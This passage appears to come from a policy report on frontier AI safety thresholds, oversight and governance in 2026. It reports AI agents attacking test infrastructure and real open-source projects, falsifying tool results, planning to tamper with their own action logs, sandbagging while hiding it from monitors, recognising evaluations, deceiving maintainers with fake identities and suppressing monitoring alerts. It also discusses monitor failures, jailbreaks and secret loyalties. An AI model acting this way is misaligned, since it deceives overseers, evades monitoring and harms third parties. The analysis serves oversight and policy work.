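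METR and Redwood did not confirm the replays. Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI that the effectiveness of safeguards was outside the scope of their investigation, and they did not see the company's technical report before publication. But their findings make one of the replays more believable. The agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, and some joined anyway because they thought it would help the other agents cheat.

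The agents were also open about their plans to deceive. At least 20% of those in the transcripts clearly expressed interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, because they wrongly believed the scorer would read it. They didn't seem interested in disguising their chain of thought, so a monitor that read it would have found plenty of evidence of these plans.

The record of their actions was less reliable. Wijk and colleagues found falsified tool results in about 7% of the transcripts. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both could be true if those logs differ from the transcripts the investigators received, but neither party says whether they do. All the falsified results the investigators found were obvious, small-scale tests, though they could not rule out subtler ones. A monitor should therefore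 not rely on a single record that the model may be able to alter.

The investigation had other limits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account, although the investigators said they had noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. There was far too much material to read by hand, so they gave much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They did not notice Sol lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

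The agents' openness in July may not carry over to Astra, which could hide deliberate underperformance when OpenAI told it to. Gooding reports that chain-of-thought monitors caught fewer than 11% of those cases on one benchmark and none on another. This is weak evidence that Astra would hide a hacking attempt without being told to, but OpenAI cannot assume that a monitor that works on July's transcripts will work equally well on Astra.

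OpenAI's monitoring of Astra runs alongside the model's work, so even a good monitor may intervene only after a harmful action has taken effect. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Developers also need models that are less inclined to attack something when a task gets hard.

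### Why two sets of tests disagree about Astra

After the break-in, OpenAI built a honeypot test to try to measure a model's inclination to go after forbidden targets. The test used the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with honeypots in the security infrastructure around the assigned task. Sol went after the forbidden targets 56% of the time. Astra never did, and it still solved some tasks legitimately. Gooding quotes a figure of 48% for Sol from OpenAI's launch announcement, so OpenAI may have used more than one version of the test or method of counting. Astra's figure was zero in both cases.

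Simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) seem to support the opposite conclusion. On 28 September, AISI reported that Astra carried out unrequested supply-chain attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

Astra's system card describes an earlier AISI simulation in more detail. According to Gooding, AISI gave Astra difficult hacking challenges that earlier attempts had failed to solve, and made it look as if internet access had been left available by accident. Other AI models simulated the results of everything Astra did, so it could not reach a real network. Astra wrote malicious contributions to simulated open-source projects and invented identities to deceive their developers. It first submitted some honest work to gain their trust.

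| Test | What the model could go after | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's honeypot test | Security infrastructure around the assigned task | 56% | 0% |
| AISI's earlier simulation, with no mention of whether internet use was allowed | Simulated open-source projects | Not given | 12% (60 of 499) |
| AISI's earlier simulation, with internet use prohibited | Simulated open-source projects | Not given | 0.4% (2 of 500) |

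The results are compatible because the tests gave the models different opportunities to misbehave. OpenAI's honeypots closely resembled the July incident, in which agents attacked the systems around their test. AISI's simulations offered a longer, less direct route through other people's software. A model might have learned to leave the test infrastructure alone without learning that open-source projects are also off limits.

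OpenAI's training could have produced that pattern. After July, the company introduced fixes for each kind of misalignment it had found in the incident, then tested Astra on tasks taken from the same evaluation. Some of Astra's improvement may therefore be limited to situations like the one in July. AISI's simulations were a better check on whether the improvement carried over to other kinds of attack.

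Instructions also made a large difference. In AISI's earlier simulation, prohibiting internet use cut the rate of attacks to about a thirtieth of what it had been. The original ExploitGym instructions told agents to use only the assigned flaw. If OpenAI kept that instruction in its honeypot test, Astra's score of zero is best compared with the 0.4% it scored when AISI set a clear limit. Clear limits are not enough on their own, since the July agents had them and spent days trying to get around them.

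Astra often recognised that AISI's environment might be simulated, which makes all of these figures harder to interpret. If it attacked because it thought nothing was real, the results are weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. But a model that attacks whenever it believes it is in a simulation is still dangerous if it can be wrong, and AISI warns that other models have mistaken a real environment for a simulation and then taken unauthorised actions.

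Astra could also have behaved better in OpenAI's test if it detected that it was being tested. Apollo Research tested Astra separately for deception and sabotage, and 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest included a statement that Astra might be in an evaluation. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were not substantial evidence either way about Astra's alignment.

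The chance of a zero score also depends on the number of test runs. Suppose a model misbehaves in 3% of runs and a developer tests it 100 times. The chance of seeing no misbehaviour is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. If the developer then launched 10,000 agents in similar conditions, it should expect about 300 to misbehave.

The disagreement is a reason for developers not to relax other safeguards on the basis of a single alignment test. Astra seems to behave better than Sol in the kind of situation that led to the July break-in. But AISI found conditions in which Astra attacked more often than OpenAI's earlier models, and an agent working on real software may well face similar conditions.

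Asking a human for permission might catch some of these cases. In the AISI runs most likely to lead to violations, Astra tried to ask for permission 81% of the time. But 27% of the time it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. A developer could address this by technically blocking certain actions until a person approves them.

### The runs on the live internet

AISI also saw this kind of behaviour outside a simulation, when agents in one of its cyber tests took unauthorised action against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks. AISI found 19 such actions in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in a single run.

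In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, using fake identities to pressure a maintainer. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. No one had told it to deceive people. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The counts imply Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21%, and Sol in 1 of its 35, or about 3%. These are poor estimates of how often either model would do this elsewhere. A single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts and other material left by an earlier one, so the runs were not independent. AISI had also misconfigured the instructions in some runs, which led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. But in other runs an agent broke the rules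 even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability, so the agents had no barrier to get past. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents began attacking real targets under those conditions. The setup does make the attacks less surprising, but AISI had not expected the agents to use their access against real people. It had previously thought it unnecessary to tell models with alignment training to avoid social engineering.

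Both testing programmes had removed classifiers to measure dangerous ability, and in both cases the agents turned to outside targets to complete a task. The AISI case doesn't show that the classifiers would have failed, because they weren't running, and AISI didn't report a replay showing that they would have worked. Some of the behaviour could have been hard for a cyber classifier to catch. For example, a fake reviewer's message supporting a code change may contain nothing that looks like an attack.

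AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic leaving one of its systems on 28 July. Staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, much faster than OpenAI had acted on its June warning. But the agents' unauthorised activity had gone undetected for three days because AISI had no monitor designed to watch the test as it ran. AISI has since begun adding one and tightening controls on internet access.

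By the time of the alert, the malicious code had already reached a human maintainer, who refused to approve it. Another member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it only inside a secure, isolated environment. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on this kind of vigilance.

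## Judging thresholds on AI research and the developer's own use

When a model could help with cyberattacks or biology, its developer mostly worries about what outsiders could do with it. Automated AI research is different because the developer is the main user. A criminal who obtained a model that designs training runs would still need an enormous number of chips to benefit from it. The developer already has the chips and data, and its staff use the model every day, so restricting outsiders' access does little to reduce the risk.

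The danger is also less direct than a cyberattack. OpenAI worries that faster research could produce new capabilities and risks more quickly than overseers can find and deal with them, until people can no longer control the system.

### What the AI research thresholds require

OpenAI rates a model High for self-improvement if its effect equals "giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", measured against how those researchers worked in 2024. The only safeguards OpenAI requires at High are security controls. It also treats High as the deadline for making significant progress on the safety and security work it will need at Critical.

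OpenAI does not require safeguards against misalignment at this level, even though a model that does much of a company's research has excellent opportunities to sabotage that research. However, a model this good at engineering may well also be High in cybersecurity, and OpenAI does require such safeguards for large-scale internal use of models with that rating. The cyber threshold could then protect against misalignment better than the AI research threshold does.

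OpenAI classes a model as Critical if it can fully automate AI research. The two signs it gives are a "superhuman research-scientist agent" and a generational improvement, such as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024, with that pace kept up for several months. OpenAI must then halt development, as at its other Critical levels.

Before its 2026 rewrite, Anthropic's policy had two levels for AI research. A model reached AI R&D-4 if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and the policy then required ASL-3 security and a written case on misalignment. A model reached AI R&D-5 if it could dramatically accelerate progress, which Anthropic defined as fitting two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. This level required stronger security than AI R&D-4.

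Anthropic still uses a doubling in the pace of progress as its threshold, though its Risk Reports have replaced much of the role of fixed protections. OpenAI's second indicator of its Critical level is a fivefold acceleration. A threefold acceleration at both companies would therefore exceed Anthropic's threshold for pace but fall well short of OpenAI's.

### Telling when a model has crossed

OpenAI's High level depends on a comparison with how its researchers worked in 2024, which nobody can now make directly. The researchers have different tools and habits today, and probably much more computing power. OpenAI could isolate the model's contribution by taking the model away from a randomly chosen group of researchers for a few months, but that would be expensive and unpopular.

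By contrast, the fivefold acceleration that would indicate Critical capability is fairly concrete, but it can only be confirmed late. If "several months" means four, OpenAI would have made 20 months of progress at the 2024 pace before it could confirm that the acceleration had lasted. A superhuman research agent might be noticeable sooner, but OpenAI doesn't say what test would identify one.

Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company as saying that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without people, "is not happening today". OpenAI also seems to think that ways of measuring progress towards it need work. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that the company proposed shared international measures of this progress, and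 rules on human oversight that would trigger an immediate review. Governments would decide whether to adopt these standards, which OpenAI does not intend as a licensing system.

According to an index Anthropic has published, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. But Anthropic has found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress.

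Both can be true because handing over a quarter of the work does not double the speed of the whole. Suppose a share p of the work passes to Claude, which does it k times as fast as people did. If everything else takes as long as before, the overall speed-up is

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

If Claude does 26% of the work (p = 0.26) at three times human speed, research speeds up by a factor of about 1.21. Even if Claude finished its share instantly, the factor would be only 1.35, because people would still have to do the other 74%. At three times human speed, Claude would have to do 75% of the work to double the pace of research.

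The formula assumes that the 26% measures the time people would otherwise have spent, but Claude may be leading many small jobs that nobody would have bothered with before. Experiments also have to wait for chips, and people have to check the results.

The same formula makes the lack of a twofold acceleration less reassuring. A very fast model could speed up research by at most a factor of 2 when it does half the work, 4 when it does three quarters, and 10 when it does nine tenths. A measure of pace could therefore stay well below a threshold for a long time and then cross it quickly. Claude's share rose by about 25 percentage points in six months, so the index may give an earlier warning than the pace of progress.

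Anthropic makes both measurements. It decides what counts as "leading" a piece of work and how to estimate progress, and it used its own models to rate the work for the index. The company has a commercial reason to report that Claude is a capable researcher, and a reason to conclude that Claude has not yet crossed a threshold that would bring more obligations. Both figures could still be accurate, but an outsider would need the underlying work records to check them.

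### When the developer is the threat

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group, possibly including the leaders of an AI company, could use advanced AI to seize power. Seizing power today takes the cooperation of many people, any of whom may refuse or tell others. AI systems that do those people's work could remove that obstacle.

They are particularly concerned about secret loyalties, in which someone trains a model to serve one person while it appears to serve everyone. If that model then helps build its successors, it might pass the loyalty on. Automated research makes this easier to hide because fewer employees see how the company trains each model. They also warn about exclusive access, where a few insiders get much better help with strategy or hacking than anyone who might oppose them. Their proposed protections include rules against such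 uses, audits for secret loyalties, and wider sharing of powerful capabilities.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), an Apollo Research report, argues for overseeing internal deployment. A company can use its best models to improve its next ones without releasing any of them, so the public and the government may not know how far it has advanced. During this time, a misaligned model could exploit its access, or the company could accumulate enough power to threaten democratic institutions. The report recommends that safety frameworks cover internal use, that companies restrict who may use these models and for what, and that companies share key information with governments.

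Refusal training and weight security, the usual defences against outsiders, do little to prevent misuse by the developer itself. A developer can undo refusal training. For an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received a "railfree" version alongside the final one, which suggests that OpenAI had a version with fewer restrictions available. Weight security keeps the model inside the company, where a dishonest executive could still misuse it. It is still worth having, because a thief could misuse the model too.

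Withholding a model from the public can also give insiders a longer lead. Suppose staff usually use a new model for three months before customers get it, and a threshold adds another three months of safety work. Their head start doubles if they keep using the model during that work, but barely changes if the company also suspends internal use.

CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber in November only to a small group of vetted customers. OpenAI said the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The restriction keeps these abilities from criminals, and OpenAI disclosed 304 critical findings to Linux's maintainers with proposed patches. But until maintainers fix such flaws, anyone with the model has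 a large advantage over anyone without it, and the public has to trust OpenAI and its chosen customers to use that advantage for defence.

OpenAI has reduced one part of this problem by reviewing models before its own staff use them for practical work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in closed environments, internal deployment, and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to move to the next stage, and OpenAI monitors all internal deployments that use tools. These safeguards should help against a misaligned model and might expose a rogue employee. They would do less against the company's leaders, who have authority over the people who read the monitoring alerts.

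### Records that other people can use

Defenders of thresholds can reasonably reply that a threshold makes secrecy harder even if its safeguards are aimed at people outside the company. Staff have to test the model and write down the result, and at OpenAI the Safety Advisory Group adds its recommendation. An executive who wanted to ignore a dangerous result would leave a record that a director, an employee or a court could later use.

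Some of these records may also become public. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The company calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ. Outsiders could learn from such data that a developer is pulling ahead, but not what its leaders are doing with the models.

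A warning also has limited value if nobody outside the company can act on it. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a general way around its safeguards, after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not verify the final version, and OpenAI had no obligation to follow its advice. That model was about to be released to the public. When a model stays inside the company, outside testers may not even know it exists.

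### The assessors inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced agreements with four outside organisations to examine its models and safeguards. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the work to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement AI companies signed in September. The assessments cover training and internal use, which pre-release tests tend to miss.

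| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether training encouraged models to subvert their developer, whether they have tried to, and whether monitors would notice | Four months; OpenAI selects the staff it can interview and can withhold some information |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run; the scope of a second assessment, on monitoring, is not settled |
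| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These terms are better in some ways than earlier ones. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published. In a pilot that summer, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to study OpenAI's monitoring. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* says that OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from that summary, and the reviewers could not independently disclose the redactions.

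Apollo will publish two reports. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms at length. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish something it learned from talking to an OpenAI employee only if it establishes it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

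In September, Sam Altman pledged to match Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators with employee-level access. The agreements fall well short of this. As thezvi points out, they are short pilots that give assessors no access to the company's Slack messages and limit whom they can talk to. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI gets to approve each member of the assessors' teams. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Three safety researchers recently fired by OpenAI also called the arrangement a retreat from Altman's pledge. They may have a grievance, but they had worked closely on the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in and knew what such a review needs.

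The assessments are better suited to finding a misaligned model than a dishonest developer. Apollo will study whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. If an executive secretly trained a model to serve him, the model would be carrying out a developer's intentions, so it might pass. Apollo might still find evidence of the loyalty in training data or records of changes to training, but only if OpenAI provides them.

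None of the four assessments focuses on checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which thezvi considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. Transluce hopes to come closer to such a check with a follow-up in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

### California's suit

On the day OpenAI announced the assessors, the California Attorney General's Office sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company's nonprofit and corporate arms, in San Francisco Superior Court. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two general laws that don't mention AI. The state's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a Civil Code provision covers ending a public nuisance, meaning something that endangers or disturbs a community.

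The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also says OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes protections during training and experiments, and that the company broke its own internal policies. These allegations concern development, so the state does not have to show that OpenAI had released the models.

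IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that in mid-November no court had ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law. The state wants court orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total at most $400,000, very little for a company of OpenAI's size. A court might count violations differently, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties.

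The California Attorney General's complaint cites an admission by OpenAI, drawn from its own records, that agents had escaped its control more than 80 times in tests. The figure is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that it is higher than OpenAI had disclosed publicly.

The suit gives some support to the argument that internal records help outsiders. However, it took an official investigation to reveal the number, and the state says OpenAI still refuses to give details of all the incidents. But an OpenAI spokesman told the Associated Press, in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that the company had engaged constructively with the state and that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major lab had identified.

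A safety framework can also become evidence in court, where a company may have to defend the promises it published about its safeguards. That gives voluntary commitments some force, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less and publish fewer embarrassing results. The complaint cites OpenAI's own report that agents the company had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts, which is the kind of finding other developers need to hear about.

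A separate private case would apply the same law to more companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which three other organisations joined, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX.

### Models that never reach the market

European law may not require a developer to report an incident if the model involved stays inside the company. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, these duties begin once a company places a model on the market. OpenAI never placed the research model that powered most of the agents in the breach on the market.

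The act largely supports that reading. It excludes research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. A recital, part of the act's explanatory introduction, also says that the duties for general-purpose models should not apply when a company uses its own model purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

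A model that writes much of the code for a commercial product is arguably essential to it, and a break-in at another company may affect the rights of that company's users. GPT-5.6 Sol powered some of the agents, so the incident might also be reportable as one involving Sol if Sol was already on the European market. This basis for reporting would not exist if OpenAI had used only the research model.

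California's frontier AI act goes further in regulating developers' internal use of their models. Large developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risk from that use, including the risk that a model will evade oversight. They must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of any assessments they make of this risk. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the first requirement.

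Even this law might miss a deliberate abuse of power, because its provision on cyberattacks applies when a model acts without meaningful human oversight. The provision might not cover an executive who used an unreleased model to attack a competitor and directed every step, even though the attack would be a crime under other laws. An employee would probably be the first to notice, but California accuses OpenAI of discouraging its employees from speaking up about safety.

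## Assessing effects on competition and the distribution of power

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) called for more attention to structural risks, which can arise without a bad actor or a faulty model. They thought people who sort AI risks into misuse and accidents tend to look only at the last step before the harm. Their example was Uber's fatal self-driving car crash in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had turned off its emergency braking because they feared that a sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars. The engineers also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have worked under the same pressure.

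AI can also create such pressure. If it let one country track another's missile submarines, both might feel pressure to strike early in a crisis, and the resulting war could be fought without any AI. In markets, AI might favour big companies so strongly that they become monopolies. Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered these as possibilities, and there is still little direct evidence for them. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) describes the structural risks of AI agents as mostly theoretical and not yet realised.

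Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* defines structural risks as harms that nobody could have prevented just by changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or safety controls. A capability threshold usually leads to controls on one company's model, so by this definition those controls alone cannot prevent structural harms. DeepMind left structural risks out of the paper's scope because the category is very large, each risk often needs its own approach, and many call for new norms or institutions that a developer can't easily supply. It did expect technical work to help indirectly. For example, if developers learn to train models towards almost any goal, regulators could require behaviour that is hard to define precisely. This division of labour is sensible as long as others address the structural risks that technical work doesn't.

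### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a structural risk that could end in catastrophe. Their argument has six steps.

1. Economies, cultures and states currently serve human interests fairly well.
2. People keep them that way deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because these systems need human work.
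3. As AI replaces that work, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Losses in one system spread to the others, as when companies use profits from automation to influence laws and public opinion.
6. People eventually can't command resources or affect what happens, and may struggle even to meet basic needs.

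The second step matters most and is easy to miss because people have always been necessary. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has a reason to educate and listen to them. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues use them as a partial precedent. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. If wages dwindled, companies would have less reason to make what ordinary people want. A government could tax AI profits and distribute the money, but people would then rely for income on a state that no longer needed them.

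All of this can happen without a criminal user or a disobedient model. Imagine an accounting model that can't write an exploit or provide information about pathogens, and always does what its customers ask. One company uses it to replace forty accountants, and its competitors follow because they can't match its prices. The model would stay below every misuse and misalignment threshold while contributing to the third step. Kulveit and colleagues likewise write that society can drift away from human interests while each AI system "successfully follows the local specification of its goals". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges a similar gap in its controls for AI agents, which do not rule out risks that spread through society to people with no connection to the agent.

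A threshold on AI research comes closest to measuring the relevant ability, since a model that can replace researchers can probably replace many other office workers. But Kulveit and colleagues think that many small improvements could be enough to erode human influence, so it is hard to say where to set the threshold. They propose tracking measures such as AI's share of the economy and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, which a developer can't determine by testing its model.

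The argument is a forecast, and nobody has observed the whole sequence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. A threshold that stopped development would interrupt that progress, but the stop would have to be long and apply to nearly everyone.

### A head start for defenders

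Thresholds might reduce structural risk by giving institutions time to adapt. This works only if the delay is long enough and people use it to prepare. The best evidence comes from cybersecurity, where two companies gave defenders access to models they withheld from the public.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), announced on 7 April, gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. The eleven named partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. In the announcement, Anthropic said it restricted access because of the model's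 hacking ability and did not name a formal threshold. In June, however, it described the project as a lesson in what to do "when models cross important capability thresholds".

The case for giving defenders access to a model first is that they look for the same flaws as attackers. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards against misuse. If the maker of an operating system fixes a flaw before then, everyone who installs the update is safer, including people who will never have access to the model. For example, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and the maintainers have fixed it. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it.

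The head start did some good. By June, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes how CERT Polska, a Polish cybersecurity team, used the company's models to help find six flaws in MikroTik's router software. MikroTik released fixes, and the team confirmed that the fixes stopped the attacks it had been seeing.

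However, Anthropic said in June that checking, disclosing and fixing flaws had become the bottleneck, rather than finding them. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page, which describes its programme for cyber defenders, listed 1,885 issues found in work on 65 open-source projects, 661 patches produced and 458 accepted by maintainers. That is about one accepted patch for every four issues, which suggests that a few weeks' head start is not enough. The share of flaws still open may be lower than three quarters, though, since one patch may fix several and some reports may be mistaken.

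The programmes also show only that a delay can help people who repair software. The flaws Mythos Preview found gave the code's maintainers a fairly clear task. A country worried about losing its tax base as wages shrink would need years of legislation, and the programmes give no evidence that delaying a model by a month or two would help much with that.

### Who gets the restricted models

A developer that decides who may use a dangerous tool also decides who gets an advantage. Glasswing gave a few dozen organisations, including some of the world's largest companies, access to Mythos Preview. This spread the model's abilities more widely than keeping it inside Anthropic would have, but concentrated them more than a public release would have.

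In June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also got access. In October Anthropic opened applications for three levels of access, under the terms in its *Cyber Verification Program*. OpenAI had introduced two levels in August with *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

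| Level | Who can apply | What it is for | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, checking flaws | Identity or business checks; basic account security |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development | Up to 75 users; background checks; evidence of professional work |
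| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test critical systems | Testing power grids, flight systems or bank transfer networks | Up to 25 users; review together with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work with general models | Identity checks; monitoring; limits on use |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Individuals and organisations | Advanced research with specialised cyber models | The same kinds of control, for work that needs the most capable cyber models |

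The levels can differ greatly. OpenAI tested how often its models would answer requests for advanced work, such as chaining exploits or getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with its usual safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays a complaint from some security researchers that the limits on Blue leave them worse off than attackers, who can use models with published weights and no guardrails. OpenAI's figures make the complaint plausible for exploit work, though Blue is meant mainly for other tasks.

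Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Selective access also benefits developers commercially. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI considers cyber defence sales a critical source of revenue. OpenAI limited Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group that included the US government. It declined to name the other organisations, so outsiders could not judge how fairly it had chosen them.

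Anthropic's terms also affect what other companies can sell. Approved organisations may use the models only for their own security unless Anthropic approves each service they offer to customers. It does not yet approve products that let customers prompt the model directly. Anthropic also sells its own security product, Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.2, so it controls a tool that possible competitors need. There is no evidence that it has used this power to favour its own product, but a regulator would normally want to watch this arrangement.

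The unequal access and the companies' control over it are well documented, but it is still unclear whether the chosen organisations have gained lasting power. Axios suggested watching whether they start building products that nobody else can match.

Both companies have taken steps that reduce the inequality. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page lists prices starting at $8 and $40 per million tokens, 68% less than its rates for Mythos Preview. In September OpenAI announced *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, a $1 billion commitment to subsidised access, training and support that state and local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers can request. A separate offer with Amazon's cloud business gives eligible providers of essential services $50,000 each in credits, up to a total of $25 million, which is enough for 500 providers. OpenAI says these credits expire in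 March 2027.

OpenAI acknowledges that models running with reduced safeguards carry more risk from both misuse and misalignment. Each new organisation given access through the programme spreads power a little more evenly, but also adds another place where a lightly restricted model could be stolen, misused or left unsupervised.

### The cost of complying

A threshold can also favour big companies if meeting its requirements costs every company about the same. Suppose a developer needs a testing team and secure facilities that cost $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 10% for one that earns $200 million.

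Capability thresholds burden small companies less than many rules do, because a company that never trains a dangerous model avoids the compliance costs. Fixed costs weigh more heavily on small companies, but costs that grow with use, such as those of OpenAI's monitoring of its models, do not. The burden is greatest for a small developer close to the frontier, which may be the competitor that would keep the leaders in check. Safety frameworks could plausibly drive such a developer out, but nobody seems to have shown that this has happened.

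There is better evidence of the burden on customers. For Red Team Access, Anthropic requires background checks and company-controlled devices. A company's in-house team must also document its security programme, for example with a recognised security certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. Smaller testing firms have an easier route, which requires at least a year in business, two certified testers and a sample of recent work. Independent researchers can't apply for this level. OpenAI lets individuals apply for Daybreak Red, so a developer can restrict a model without excluding them.

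### Racing under a shared rule

Companies might race less if the same threshold slowed all of them, so it matters which companies the rule binds.

Suppose two companies are competing for profits worth 100, and each can test its model for two months or two weeks. If they test for the same time, each gets 50. If only one tests for two weeks, it gets 70 and the other gets 30. Every hurried release also costs each company 5 on average, because accidents damage the whole industry.

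| | Company B tests for two months | Company B tests for two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Company A tests for two months | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 25, B gets 65 |
| Company A tests for two weeks | A gets 65, B gets 25 | A gets 40, B gets 40 |

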